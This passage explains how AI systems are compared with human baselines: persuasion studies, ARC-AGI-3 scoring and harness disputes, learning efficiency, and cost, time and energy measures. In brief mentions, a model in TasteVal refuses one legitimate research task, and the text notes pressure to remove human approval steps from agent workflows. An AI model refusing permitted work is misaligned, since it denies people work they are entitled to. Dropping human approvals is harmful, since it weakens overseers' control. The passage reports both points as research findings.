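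Persuasion has no perfect score, and different people may respond to different arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Neither the researchers nor the chat software told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

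The table shows each human group's effect on agreement, compared with the control group, and the AI's lead over that human group. Both are in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | UK-representative sample of online workers; no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
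| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; seven days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semifinalists in a major international competition; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI beat every group, but its lead over random laypeople was nearly twice its lead over the debaters. Professional experience didn't guarantee a tougher baseline, since the canvassers did about as well as the laypeople selected by tournament. Every group except the random laypeople could win prizes of up to £1,000, so the experts probably didn't lose for lack of incentive.

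Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average effect afterward was 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, although the improvement over their earlier performance was not statistically significant. The AI's effect in the same experiment was 4.1 points higher.

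The AI's lead over the coached debaters did disappear when the researchers held the AI to message lengths and response times similar to the debaters'. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds.

The fair comparison depends on the claim. A campaign manager choosing between software and staff should look at the unrestricted AI, because nobody would slow it down in real use. The restricted version is the better test of whether AI argues more skillfully than humans, and the study found no advantage for it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version, and groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive. The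 result is specific to typed conversations between strangers. Champion debaters might do better aloud, where typing speed doesn't matter.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked with an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's increase was more than three times as large, a difference of 14.7 pence per person. The share of people who gave anything was also 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI.

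The comparison also depended on when the effects were measured. Among participants from the first three experiments who answered a survey 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead in points had shrunk by almost three quarters, but the ratio of the two effects had grown from about 1.8 to nearly 5 because the human effect was by then indistinguishable from zero. The difference in points is therefore the better summary here.

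### How baselines go wrong

Many published baselines lack the details needed to judge them. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons between people and models.

Kang and colleagues found similar gaps in 101 reports on image-question benchmarks. Fifty-two had no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit. Some of the underlying studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, calls for developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how long they had, what resources they could use and how the testers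 recruited them.

With few participants or few questions, chance can determine who scores higher. Converting percentages back into counts often reveals the problem. In the FrontierMath competition, the model led 22 percent to 19 percent, a difference of about two-thirds of a question.

Self-selection occurs when the people who volunteer differ from the group they are supposed to represent. Readers can check for it in the description of how participants were recruited. The FrontierMath participants were mostly local to Boston, where specialists in some fields, such as analysis, are scarce, and this may have made the baseline too easy to beat. A baseline for "adults" drawn from visitors to a puzzle website would instead be too hard to beat.

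Testers can also make people look better by dropping those who fail. Suppose ten people try a task, six finish in an hour each, and four give up after three hours each. Counting only the finishers gives a perfect success rate and an average of one hour. Counting everyone gives a 60 percent success rate and three hours of work per finished task. This difference also matters for the human task times in time-horizon studies. A gap between the number of people who started and the number in the results is a warning sign. In the persuasion experiments, 3.5 to 5 percent of matched participants left before the final measurement, and the AI still led in a check for the possible effect of these losses.

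Unequal tools can be harder to spot, because even the screen can put people at a disadvantage. On V*, a benchmark of small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95 percent, but people in the *HumanVQA* experiment reached only 60.6 percent even with unlimited viewing time. The two figures come from different question sets and answer formats. Kang and colleagues also suspect that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size display, and they recommend letting people zoom in. Readers should check whether a study lists the tools and number of attempts each side was allowed.

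Finally, a model may have seen the test questions in its training data. The usual sign is a score that drops sharply on new questions of the same difficulty. People can have the same advantage, so testers for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, also have to consider what players have seen before. Epoch AI's organizers had to remove one question from the FrontierMath competition because a participant had written it.

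## Measuring learning speed

The experience an AI system needs to learn a new task is hard to count, because people use "learning" for three different processes. The first is training, in which developers use text and practice tasks to set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The second happens after release, when the model can learn a new task on the spot, for example by working out a game's rules from the first few moves. The third is retaining what it learned after the session ends, which it may not do.

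These processes blend together in people. A new bookkeeper draws on years of schooling, learns the firm's software in a few days and still knows it a month later. A language model might learn the same software from one page of instructions, but only after training on trillions of words, and it might have to read the page again the next day. The claim that machines learn faster than people could therefore be true of learning from the instructions but false of the initial training and of retention.

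### Chollet's measure

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed an influential definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to judging AI by skill alone, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at one task by supplying enough practice data or built-in rules. A chess program's strength says little about how quickly it could learn another game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is:

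skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

- Skill is the level of performance the system reaches.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the practice nor the system's starting knowledge supplied.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system had at the start.
- Experience is the amount of new, relevant information it received while learning.

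The full formula averages this over the courses of practice that could lead to the skill, weights each task by its value to the tester, and then averages the results over a stated range of tasks.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill, counted as 1, at a card game with a generalization difficulty of 0.4. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.1 and the other needs 0.3. The first scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.1), or 2, and the second scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1. Someone who only watched them play afterward would see no difference. A system whose programmers had written in the whole solution would score zero, because it would have nothing left to generalize.

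Nobody can calculate these scores for real systems. Chollet defines the quantities using the length of the shortest program that solves the task, which, like the complexity term in Legg and Hutter's formula, cannot be computed. A tester would also need to know how much of the solution was already in a person's brain or a model's weights. Chollet's formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. A tester can choose tasks for which all test takers have roughly the same starting knowledge, then measure how much experience each one needs.

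### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds tests on this principle. Its first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used still puzzles in which the test taker infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third, a set of 135 small video games. The public can play 25 of them, and the foundation keeps 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its annual competition.

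A game proceeds as follows:

1. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Nothing explains the controls or the aim. AI models get a short prompt telling them that they are playing a game and should win.
2. The player takes one action, which may be pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. The game waits for each action, so reflexes don't matter.
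3. The picture changes, and the player tries to work out what the action did.
4. When the player reaches a winning position, which they also have to discover, the next level begins.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random play sometimes solves it, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

To equalize starting knowledge, the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys. Players need only what the paper calls "core knowledge", such as knowing that objects persist and collide, that things fall, and that some objects pursue goals. They also tried to stop one game from serving as practice for another. They rejected a pair of games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs.

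Only actions in the game count toward the score, so a model can reason for an hour before pressing a key without penalty. The test therefore measures learning speed by the amount of experience a model uses rather than by elapsed time.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows why a single level would not be enough. It examines 160 replays from two models that both scored below 0.5 percent. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The theory happened to work there, but the second level required pushing shapes into matching places, and the model never recovered. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Breakout and other games from their training data, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply.

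### Turning actions into a score

The foundation compares the number of actions the AI took on each level with a human baseline:

level score = [the smaller of 1.15 and (human actions / AI actions)]²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 100 percent. One that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Squaring penalizes trial and error more heavily, since without it the AI that took 20 actions would score 50 percent. In official runs, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4 percent. The 100-action attempt would be stopped, unfinished, after 50 actions.

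The 1.15 limit prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The paper's text puts the maximum score for a level at 115 percent, but its printed formula gives about 132 percent. Because no game can score more than 100 percent, this discrepancy affects only how much a quick level can make up for a slow one.

Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the sixth has a weight of 6, out of a total of 21. A model that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29 percent, for that game. The final score is the average over all the games.

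### Who set the human baseline

The foundation recruited members of the public and had about ten of them try each game at a test center in San Francisco. It paid participants $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. The designers kept a game only if at least two people completed every level.

This is what the foundation means when it reports that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Individual people did much worse: the counts for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. An average tester would therefore score well below 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score on the public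 games at 48 percent.

The baseline also changed within weeks of the launch. At first the foundation used the second-best of ten players and capped each level at 100 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026 it switched to the median player on each level and raised the cap to 115 percent. ARC Prize gave two reasons. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck. The old cap also kept a player who beat the baseline easily on every level but one from reaching 100 percent overall.

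Both reasons are sensible, but the new standard is easier. If the second-best player finishes a level in 10 actions and the median player in 15, an AI that takes 15 would have scored 44 percent under the March rule but scores 100 percent under the April rule. ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together affected scores by about half a percentage point, but frontier models scored below 1 percent at the time. The change matters more for systems near the top of the scale, where "human level" now means matching the median player instead of the second-best.

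That group includes only people who completed the level, so the baseline is harder to beat than a typical person. The group can also be very small. Only two of the 12 people who tried one public game finished its last level.

### From 0.5 percent to 100 percent in nine months

In March 2026 the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent on ARC-AGI-3. By late July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize calls the second type of harness a provider adapter.

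Later models have gone further. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100 percent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results as they stood in early December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
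| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The number of actions reveals more about learning speed than the overall score does. In a run that used the adapter and scored 98.6 percent, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median finisher on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after the machines could win.

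The replays suggest that Astra did this by turning each game into its own shorthand, which recorded where objects were, which controls moved them and what sequence of changes would solve the level. Models in the spring had often identified what a key did without inferring a general rule from it.

This is strong evidence that the best AI systems can now learn a small, unfamiliar game with less trial and error than most people. It doesn't extend to everything people learn on the job. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A new sales manager has to learn from customers who behave inconsistently, and may wait months to find out whether a decision was right.

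### The dispute over harnesses

The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent comes from what the model can remember between moves. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores in July, it found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

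Chollet accepted most of the argument. In a reply reported by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but approved of general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue". ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort show how much memory matters. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum. With the adapter, it stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 percent, even with reasoning effort set to "none". This no-effort run beat the maximum-effort run in the standard harness by 34 points (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Most likely, Astra could work out the rules in both setups but kept losing them in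 the standard harness.

Constantin's headline goes too far, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of help in July and scored only 38.3 percent, on public games that are easier than the private ones Astra faced. Most of the difference between Sol's score and Astra's must therefore come from the model. Constantin is right about the comparison that spread widely at Astra's launch, between Astra's 99.9 percent with the adapter and Sol's 7.8 percent without it. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent.

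The adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, because the human testers could also remember their thoughts from one key press to the next. Astra's 62.7 percent would probably beat the average tester anyway, given OpenAI's estimate of 48 percent on easier games. For ranking models from different companies, the standard harness has the advantage of giving every model the same interface, although that interface may suit some models better than others.

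Neither harness contains strategies for the games, but other harnesses give models much more help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the game so far and use it to plan moves. Their 99 percent is hard to compare with the official scores because they used the public games, used another model to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. A custom harness may also not work on new games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness from Duke University, scored 97.1 percent on a version of one game and zero on another.

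### Counting the training

ARC-AGI-3 starts counting at the first move of a game, but both players already have a great deal of experience. For a language model, that experience is mostly text. Alex Warstadt and colleagues launched the BabyLM Challenge in 2023, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. They estimated that children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year, or less than 100 million by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is about 27 trillion words, or about 270,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard.

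The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because Qwen3 also learned over a hundred languages, computer programming and a good deal of law and medicine. The BabyLM contest gives a better comparison by limiting training text to 100 million words. The first contest's winning models did better on its language tests than some models trained on trillions of words, although the winners went over the same text many times. Learning grammar, at least, doesn't seem to require trillions of words, but nobody has shown that a model could acquire the rest of a frontier system's skills from 100 million.

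Words are also only part of a child's experience. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much raw data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. That weakens any comparison based on words alone, but vision can't fully explain how children learn language from so few words, since children born blind also learn to speak fluently.

A more basic disagreement is whether evolution should count as part of human training. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped a newborn's brain, while a model starts from random numbers. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, to a crude form of evolution. On this view, the fair comparison with a child's learning begins only after pretraining, so the 27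 trillion words should not count against the model.

The size of the human genome limits the analogy between pretraining and evolution. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes, and only some of them affect the brain. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up more than a thousand times as much space. Evolution could have supplied a good way of learning and some basic expectations about objects and people, but not French vocabulary or the rules of accounting. Pretraining also supplies that kind of knowledge, so it provides some of what humans get from evolution and much of what they learn in school.

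An employer who wants to know how soon a system will master the firm's procedures can ignore the system's initial training, because the developer has already done it. That training does matter when asking whether machines could master a field with little written material to train on.

Training can also undermine the test. A developer could generate millions of games resembling those in ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them, so the test's games would no longer be very new to it. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier tests, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched colors to the numbers that represent them in ARC puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned this code or the test. The foundation responded by making the private games in ARC-AGI-3 very different from the public ones. This makes targeted practice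 less useful, but a high score still can't show how much of it a model has had.

### Learning after release

Ordinary use doesn't change the weights of most released models. Developers could update the weights during use, but training a network on new material tends to make it worse at tasks it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories.

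Some systems do adjust their weights while working on a task. In test-time training, a program briefly trains the model on the few examples in a puzzle before the model answers. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this method reached 53.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles in 2024, and the team that won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 also used it. The adjustments help with the current puzzle, which is much less than accumulating skills over a career.

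The strongest results of 2026 come from leaving the model's weights unchanged and giving it a place to store notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on an open model that ran on a single graphics processor without internet access. Its agents test ideas about a game in short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful code in files that remain available when the model's working text fills up. The system scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard without training on any of the test games. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize for a research paper on a related approach, which gives the model a complete record of what it saw and did and lets it search that record with code.

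For many jobs, good notes may be enough. A model that reads a file on the firm's invoicing rules every morning could do the work as well as a clerk who remembers them. Copies of a model can share one file. But notes preserve mistakes as well as facts. A model that recorded the teleporting theory from Claude's game would start every later level with it. Skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging when a client is about to leave, may be impossible to write down.

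ARC-AGI-3 can't show how far this goes, because each game starts afresh and most human attempts lasted only a few minutes. A better test would give a system a series of related jobs over several months, with and without its accumulated notes, and give new employees the same jobs. If the system with notes needed fewer examples for each new job, and still did well when early jobs were repeated, it would be learning the way an employee does.

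## Measuring efficiency in time, money and energy

A system that learns from very little experience may still be slow, expensive or power-hungry. An ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't show how much time, money or energy a system uses, so an employer choosing between a machine and a person needs separate figures for each. *ARC-AGI-3* recognizes that time, computing and risk are also resources, but it represents them all by a count of actions, a choice it calls "opinionated".

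### Holding quality fixed

Efficiency means little unless the quality of the result is fixed, so testers set a target score and look for the cheapest or fastest way to reach it. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI agents, describes one such test, a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a small language model on eight graphics processors until its prediction errors fall to a set level, and the fastest time wins.

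In a review of such measures, METR (2026) compares machines with people by dividing the human cost of reaching a score by the machine's cost of reaching the same score. If an accountant charges $200 for a correct tax return and a program produces one for $10, the ratio is 20.

Machines often fail and try again, so the review also covers cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. A program that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $8 per correct result. This assumes that checking results is free. If checking each attempt takes $10 worth of a person's time, each attempt costs $12 and each correct result costs $48.

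A ratio that holds at one level of quality may not hold at another. METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a recent human record. From interviews with two prolific contributors and other evidence, it estimated very roughly that people spend $2,500 worth of labor on each further 1 percent improvement. It put the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress at between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. The better agents were good value below that budget, but people were better value above it because the agents stopped finding improvements. METR expects such crossing points to disappear once agents outperform people at every budget.

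Experiments made up about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most of these runs, so a comparison of model prices alone would have left out most of the spending.

### The cost of a game in ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 scored 99.9 percent and cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private set. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. On these figures, Astra cost about 27 times as much per game as a person.

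But this comparison ignores that Astra finished nearly every game, while people finished only 42 percent of their attempts at the public ones. Dividing $12.78 by 0.42 and adding the $5 bonus for finishing gives about $35 per finished game, which makes Astra roughly ten times as expensive. People probably finish fewer of the private games, which are harder. Even if only two in ten people finished, roughly the minimum for a game to be included, each finished game would cost about $69, a fifth of Astra's cost.

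The gap in energy is probably far wider. ARC Prize assumes that a brain runs on 20 watts, which over a 90-minute session comes to 0.6 cents' worth of electricity, or 0.067 cents per game. Astra's $342 per game isn't directly comparable because it also covers chips, buildings and staff. But if electricity made up only 1 percent of that bill, at ARC Prize's price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, Astra would have used about 17 kilowatt-hours per game, some 5,000 times as much as the brain.

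Astra was therefore ahead of the median finisher on experience, with about half as many actions per level, while trailing people badly on money and almost certainly on energy. (The run in which ARC Prize counted the actions was slightly cheaper, at about $315 per game.)

Lowering Astra's reasoning effort didn't save money. With OpenAI's own memory features, its run at maximum effort cost $17,332, while its run with no reasoning effort cost $23,457 and scored lower. A likely explanation is that thinking more before each move reduced the number of moves needed later. A tester looking for the cheapest way to reach a score has to try several settings.

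### Working time

Machines' clearest advantage is in output speed. In the persuasion experiments, the unrestricted AI produced more than 500 times as many words per second as the debate champions. The human partner still had to read each message and type a reply, so the conversations weren't 500 times shorter.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

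overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose a consultant spends eight hours writing a report and two hours discussing it with the client. If an AI does the writing ten times faster, p is 0.8 and s is 10. The job takes 2.8 hours instead of ten, so the overall speed-up is about 3.6. Even if the writing took no time, the two hours of discussion would limit the speed-up to 5.

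AI companies are running into this limit in their own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI does not expect the pace of research to rise in proportion, because it thinks the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and the supply of computing will also hold them back. Agents' success already varies widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

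Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. Amdahl's law helps explain why the overall gain can be so much smaller, since an eightfold speed-up in coding would double the overall pace if coding had taken up 57 percent of the time. However, the law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, and people tend to write more code when it is easier to produce.

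Running more copies of a system saves time only when the work can be divided. A thousand copies can translate a thousand contracts at once, but they can't speed up a chain of a thousand experiments in which each one depends on the previous result. Requiring a person to approve every step slows the chain further, which creates pressure to remove the approvals.

### TasteVal

When experiments are the slow part of a job, it matters how much a researcher learns from each one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight open-ended AI research problems, in areas such as selecting training data and adapting existing models. The person or model being tested describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a graphics processor built for AI,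 within 120 hours of elapsed time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts worked under the same limits, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

The benchmark holds quality fixed by comparing each pair of attempts at the final score of the worse one. If the model passes the expert's final score after 20 of its 40 hours, its "compute multiplier" is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn treated as missing data.

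The multiplier of the best available models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of their final results, ignoring the computing used, has doubled every 14.6 months and shows no sign of accelerating. The recent surge therefore comes mostly from models reaching good results sooner, rather than from better final results.

In TasteVal, the AI cost less than the human, the reverse of the result in ARC-AGI-3. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert, about 32 times as much. Much of the reversal comes from the cost of human time, because a person can try an ARC-AGI-3 game in about ten minutes, whereas TasteVal's research tasks took days of expensive expert time.

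Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the problem, the hardware and the coding agent, so the 2.3-fold advantage doesn't measure skill at choosing a problem worth solving. Separating the coding from the experimental design doesn't seem to have distorted the scores much, since Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when directing the coding agent and 0.80 when it did both jobs. A larger limitation is that TasteVal runs one experiment at a time, while AI companies run many at once. A longer series of experiments gives a researcher more chances to learn from earlier results, and extra processors can't fully replace those chances.

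The 40-hour budget also excludes the model's own thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it used experimental computing an estimated 1.38 times as efficiently, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The total cost rose by 53 percent. A lab with plenty of money but few processors might accept that trade.

Finally, every task comes with a clear, quick score, which real research often lacks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 on versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts didn't attempt these harder versions, and their results might have fallen too if they had.

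A multiplier of 2.3 would make a whole research program less than 2.3 times faster, because it wouldn't shorten the wait for experiments. If that wait took up half of the original time, the overall speed-up would be about 1.4 times, by Amdahl's law.

### How fast prices fall

Cost comparisons go out of date quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked what it cost to run entire benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price of a given score fell about five- to tenfold per year. Better algorithms accounted for roughly a threefold fall each year, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition accounted for the rest. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the price fell 31-fold per year for scores in the highest band but only 1.7-fold for scores in the lowest.

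Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline between January 2025 and July 2026. After adjusting for the rising capability of the models on sale, Zhu estimates that the price per token fell about 40 percent a year (95 percent interval about 10 to 59 percent), compared with 90 percent for a tenfold fall. Zhu's data did not establish a decline in the price per completed task.

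The two studies probably disagree partly because they describe different buyers' costs. Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest way to reach a given score, which suits a buyer who switches models whenever a better deal appears. When they included models that weren't the best value, the estimated decline was smaller by almost a factor of two. A customer who never switches saves the least. Zhu's comparison of the same models over time shows costs falling by only about 7 percent a year.

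Cost comparisons also depend on the unit. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But newer models often generate many more tokens before they answer. If a model's price per token is a third as high but it uses six times as many tokens, each task costs twice as much.

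A much cheaper model may not match the quality of a more expensive one. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model, with GPT-5.5, which had been OpenAI's flagship eleven weeks earlier. Luna costs a fifth as much per token, and the paper concludes that recent flagship capability now costs about 20 percent of the flagship price. But Luna did worse than GPT-5.5 on 14 of the 23 benchmarks reported for both. On a test of recalling details from long texts, Luna scored 41.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5 percent. The paper's conclusion may hold for a programmer, but not for a law firm that searches long case files.

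The best available performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold per year. Ord explains why this matters for forecasts based on the length of tasks that agents can complete. If the longest tasks they can complete triple in length each year and the cost of completing them also triples, agents' cost relative to a person's stays the same. If cost grows faster than task length, agents become less competitive on their hardest tasks, even as last year's hardest tasks get cheaper.

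### Energy per answer

Developers publish much less about energy than about prices. In August 2025, Google said that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and data-center overhead, 33 times less than a year earlier. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain how OpenAI calculated this. Earlier that year, Epoch AI independently estimated that a typical query used about 0.3 watt-hours.

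A 20-watt brain takes 43 seconds to use 0.24 watt-hours, the energy Google reported for one model call. If the answer saves someone more than 43 seconds of thought, the machine has used less energy than the brain would have, although the brain uses nearly as much energy when it isn't working on anything. But an agent may call a model thousands of times in one job. A thousand calls at 0.24 watt-hours each would use as much energy as a brain does in 12 hours, and calls with long inputs or a lot of reasoning would use more.

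Another measure divides accuracy by power. In *Import AI 435*, Clark describes research from Stanford University and Together AI that found accuracy per watt improved 5.3-fold in two years for models that people can run on their own computers. The test covered single questions in chat and reasoning, not long tasks. Watts measure the rate of energy use, so accuracy per watt ignores how long an answer takes. If two laptops draw 50 watts and answer equally well, but one takes ten seconds and the other 100, they score the same even though the slower one uses ten times as much energy per answer. For comparisons with people, watt-hours per correct answer would be a better measure.

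### When to count training

All these figures either leave out the cost of training the model or include only the part the developer recovers through its prices. Whether to count the training cost depends on who is deciding. A customer choosing between a finished model and a person can look only at the listed price. A developer deciding whether to train a new model has to include the training cost, and so does anyone asking whether machines use fewer of society's resources than people.

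The cost per use is then the training cost divided by the number of uses, plus the cost of running the model once. Suppose training costs $1 billion, each task costs $2 to run, and a person would do the task equally well for $20:

| Number of tasks | Training cost per task | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1,000 | $1,002 |
| 100 million | $10 | $12 |
| 10 billion | $0.10 | $2.10 |

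The model saves $18 on each task, so it becomes cheaper than people after about 56 million tasks. For a popular chatbot, training soon becomes a small part of the cost of each answer. For a specialized model that designs a few hundred bridges, training could be nearly the whole cost of each design. The same calculation works for energy. The result depends on how many times the model is used before a newer one replaces it, which may happen in only a few months.

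A comparison that includes the model's training should also include the person's. Schooling and professional training are expensive, and every new worker needs them, whereas copies of a model share one training run. To avoid counting the model's training twice, testers should add a share of its cost to the developer's running costs rather than to the price customers pay, which may already cover part of it.

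How a model is trained can affect how much it costs to run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses Ord's argument that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successes on practice tasks, improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. If that is right, much of the expense recurs with every task and can't be spread across more users the way training costs can. Epoch AI objects that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, and that there is little data on how the benefits of reinforcement learning grow with spending.

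## Measuring creativity

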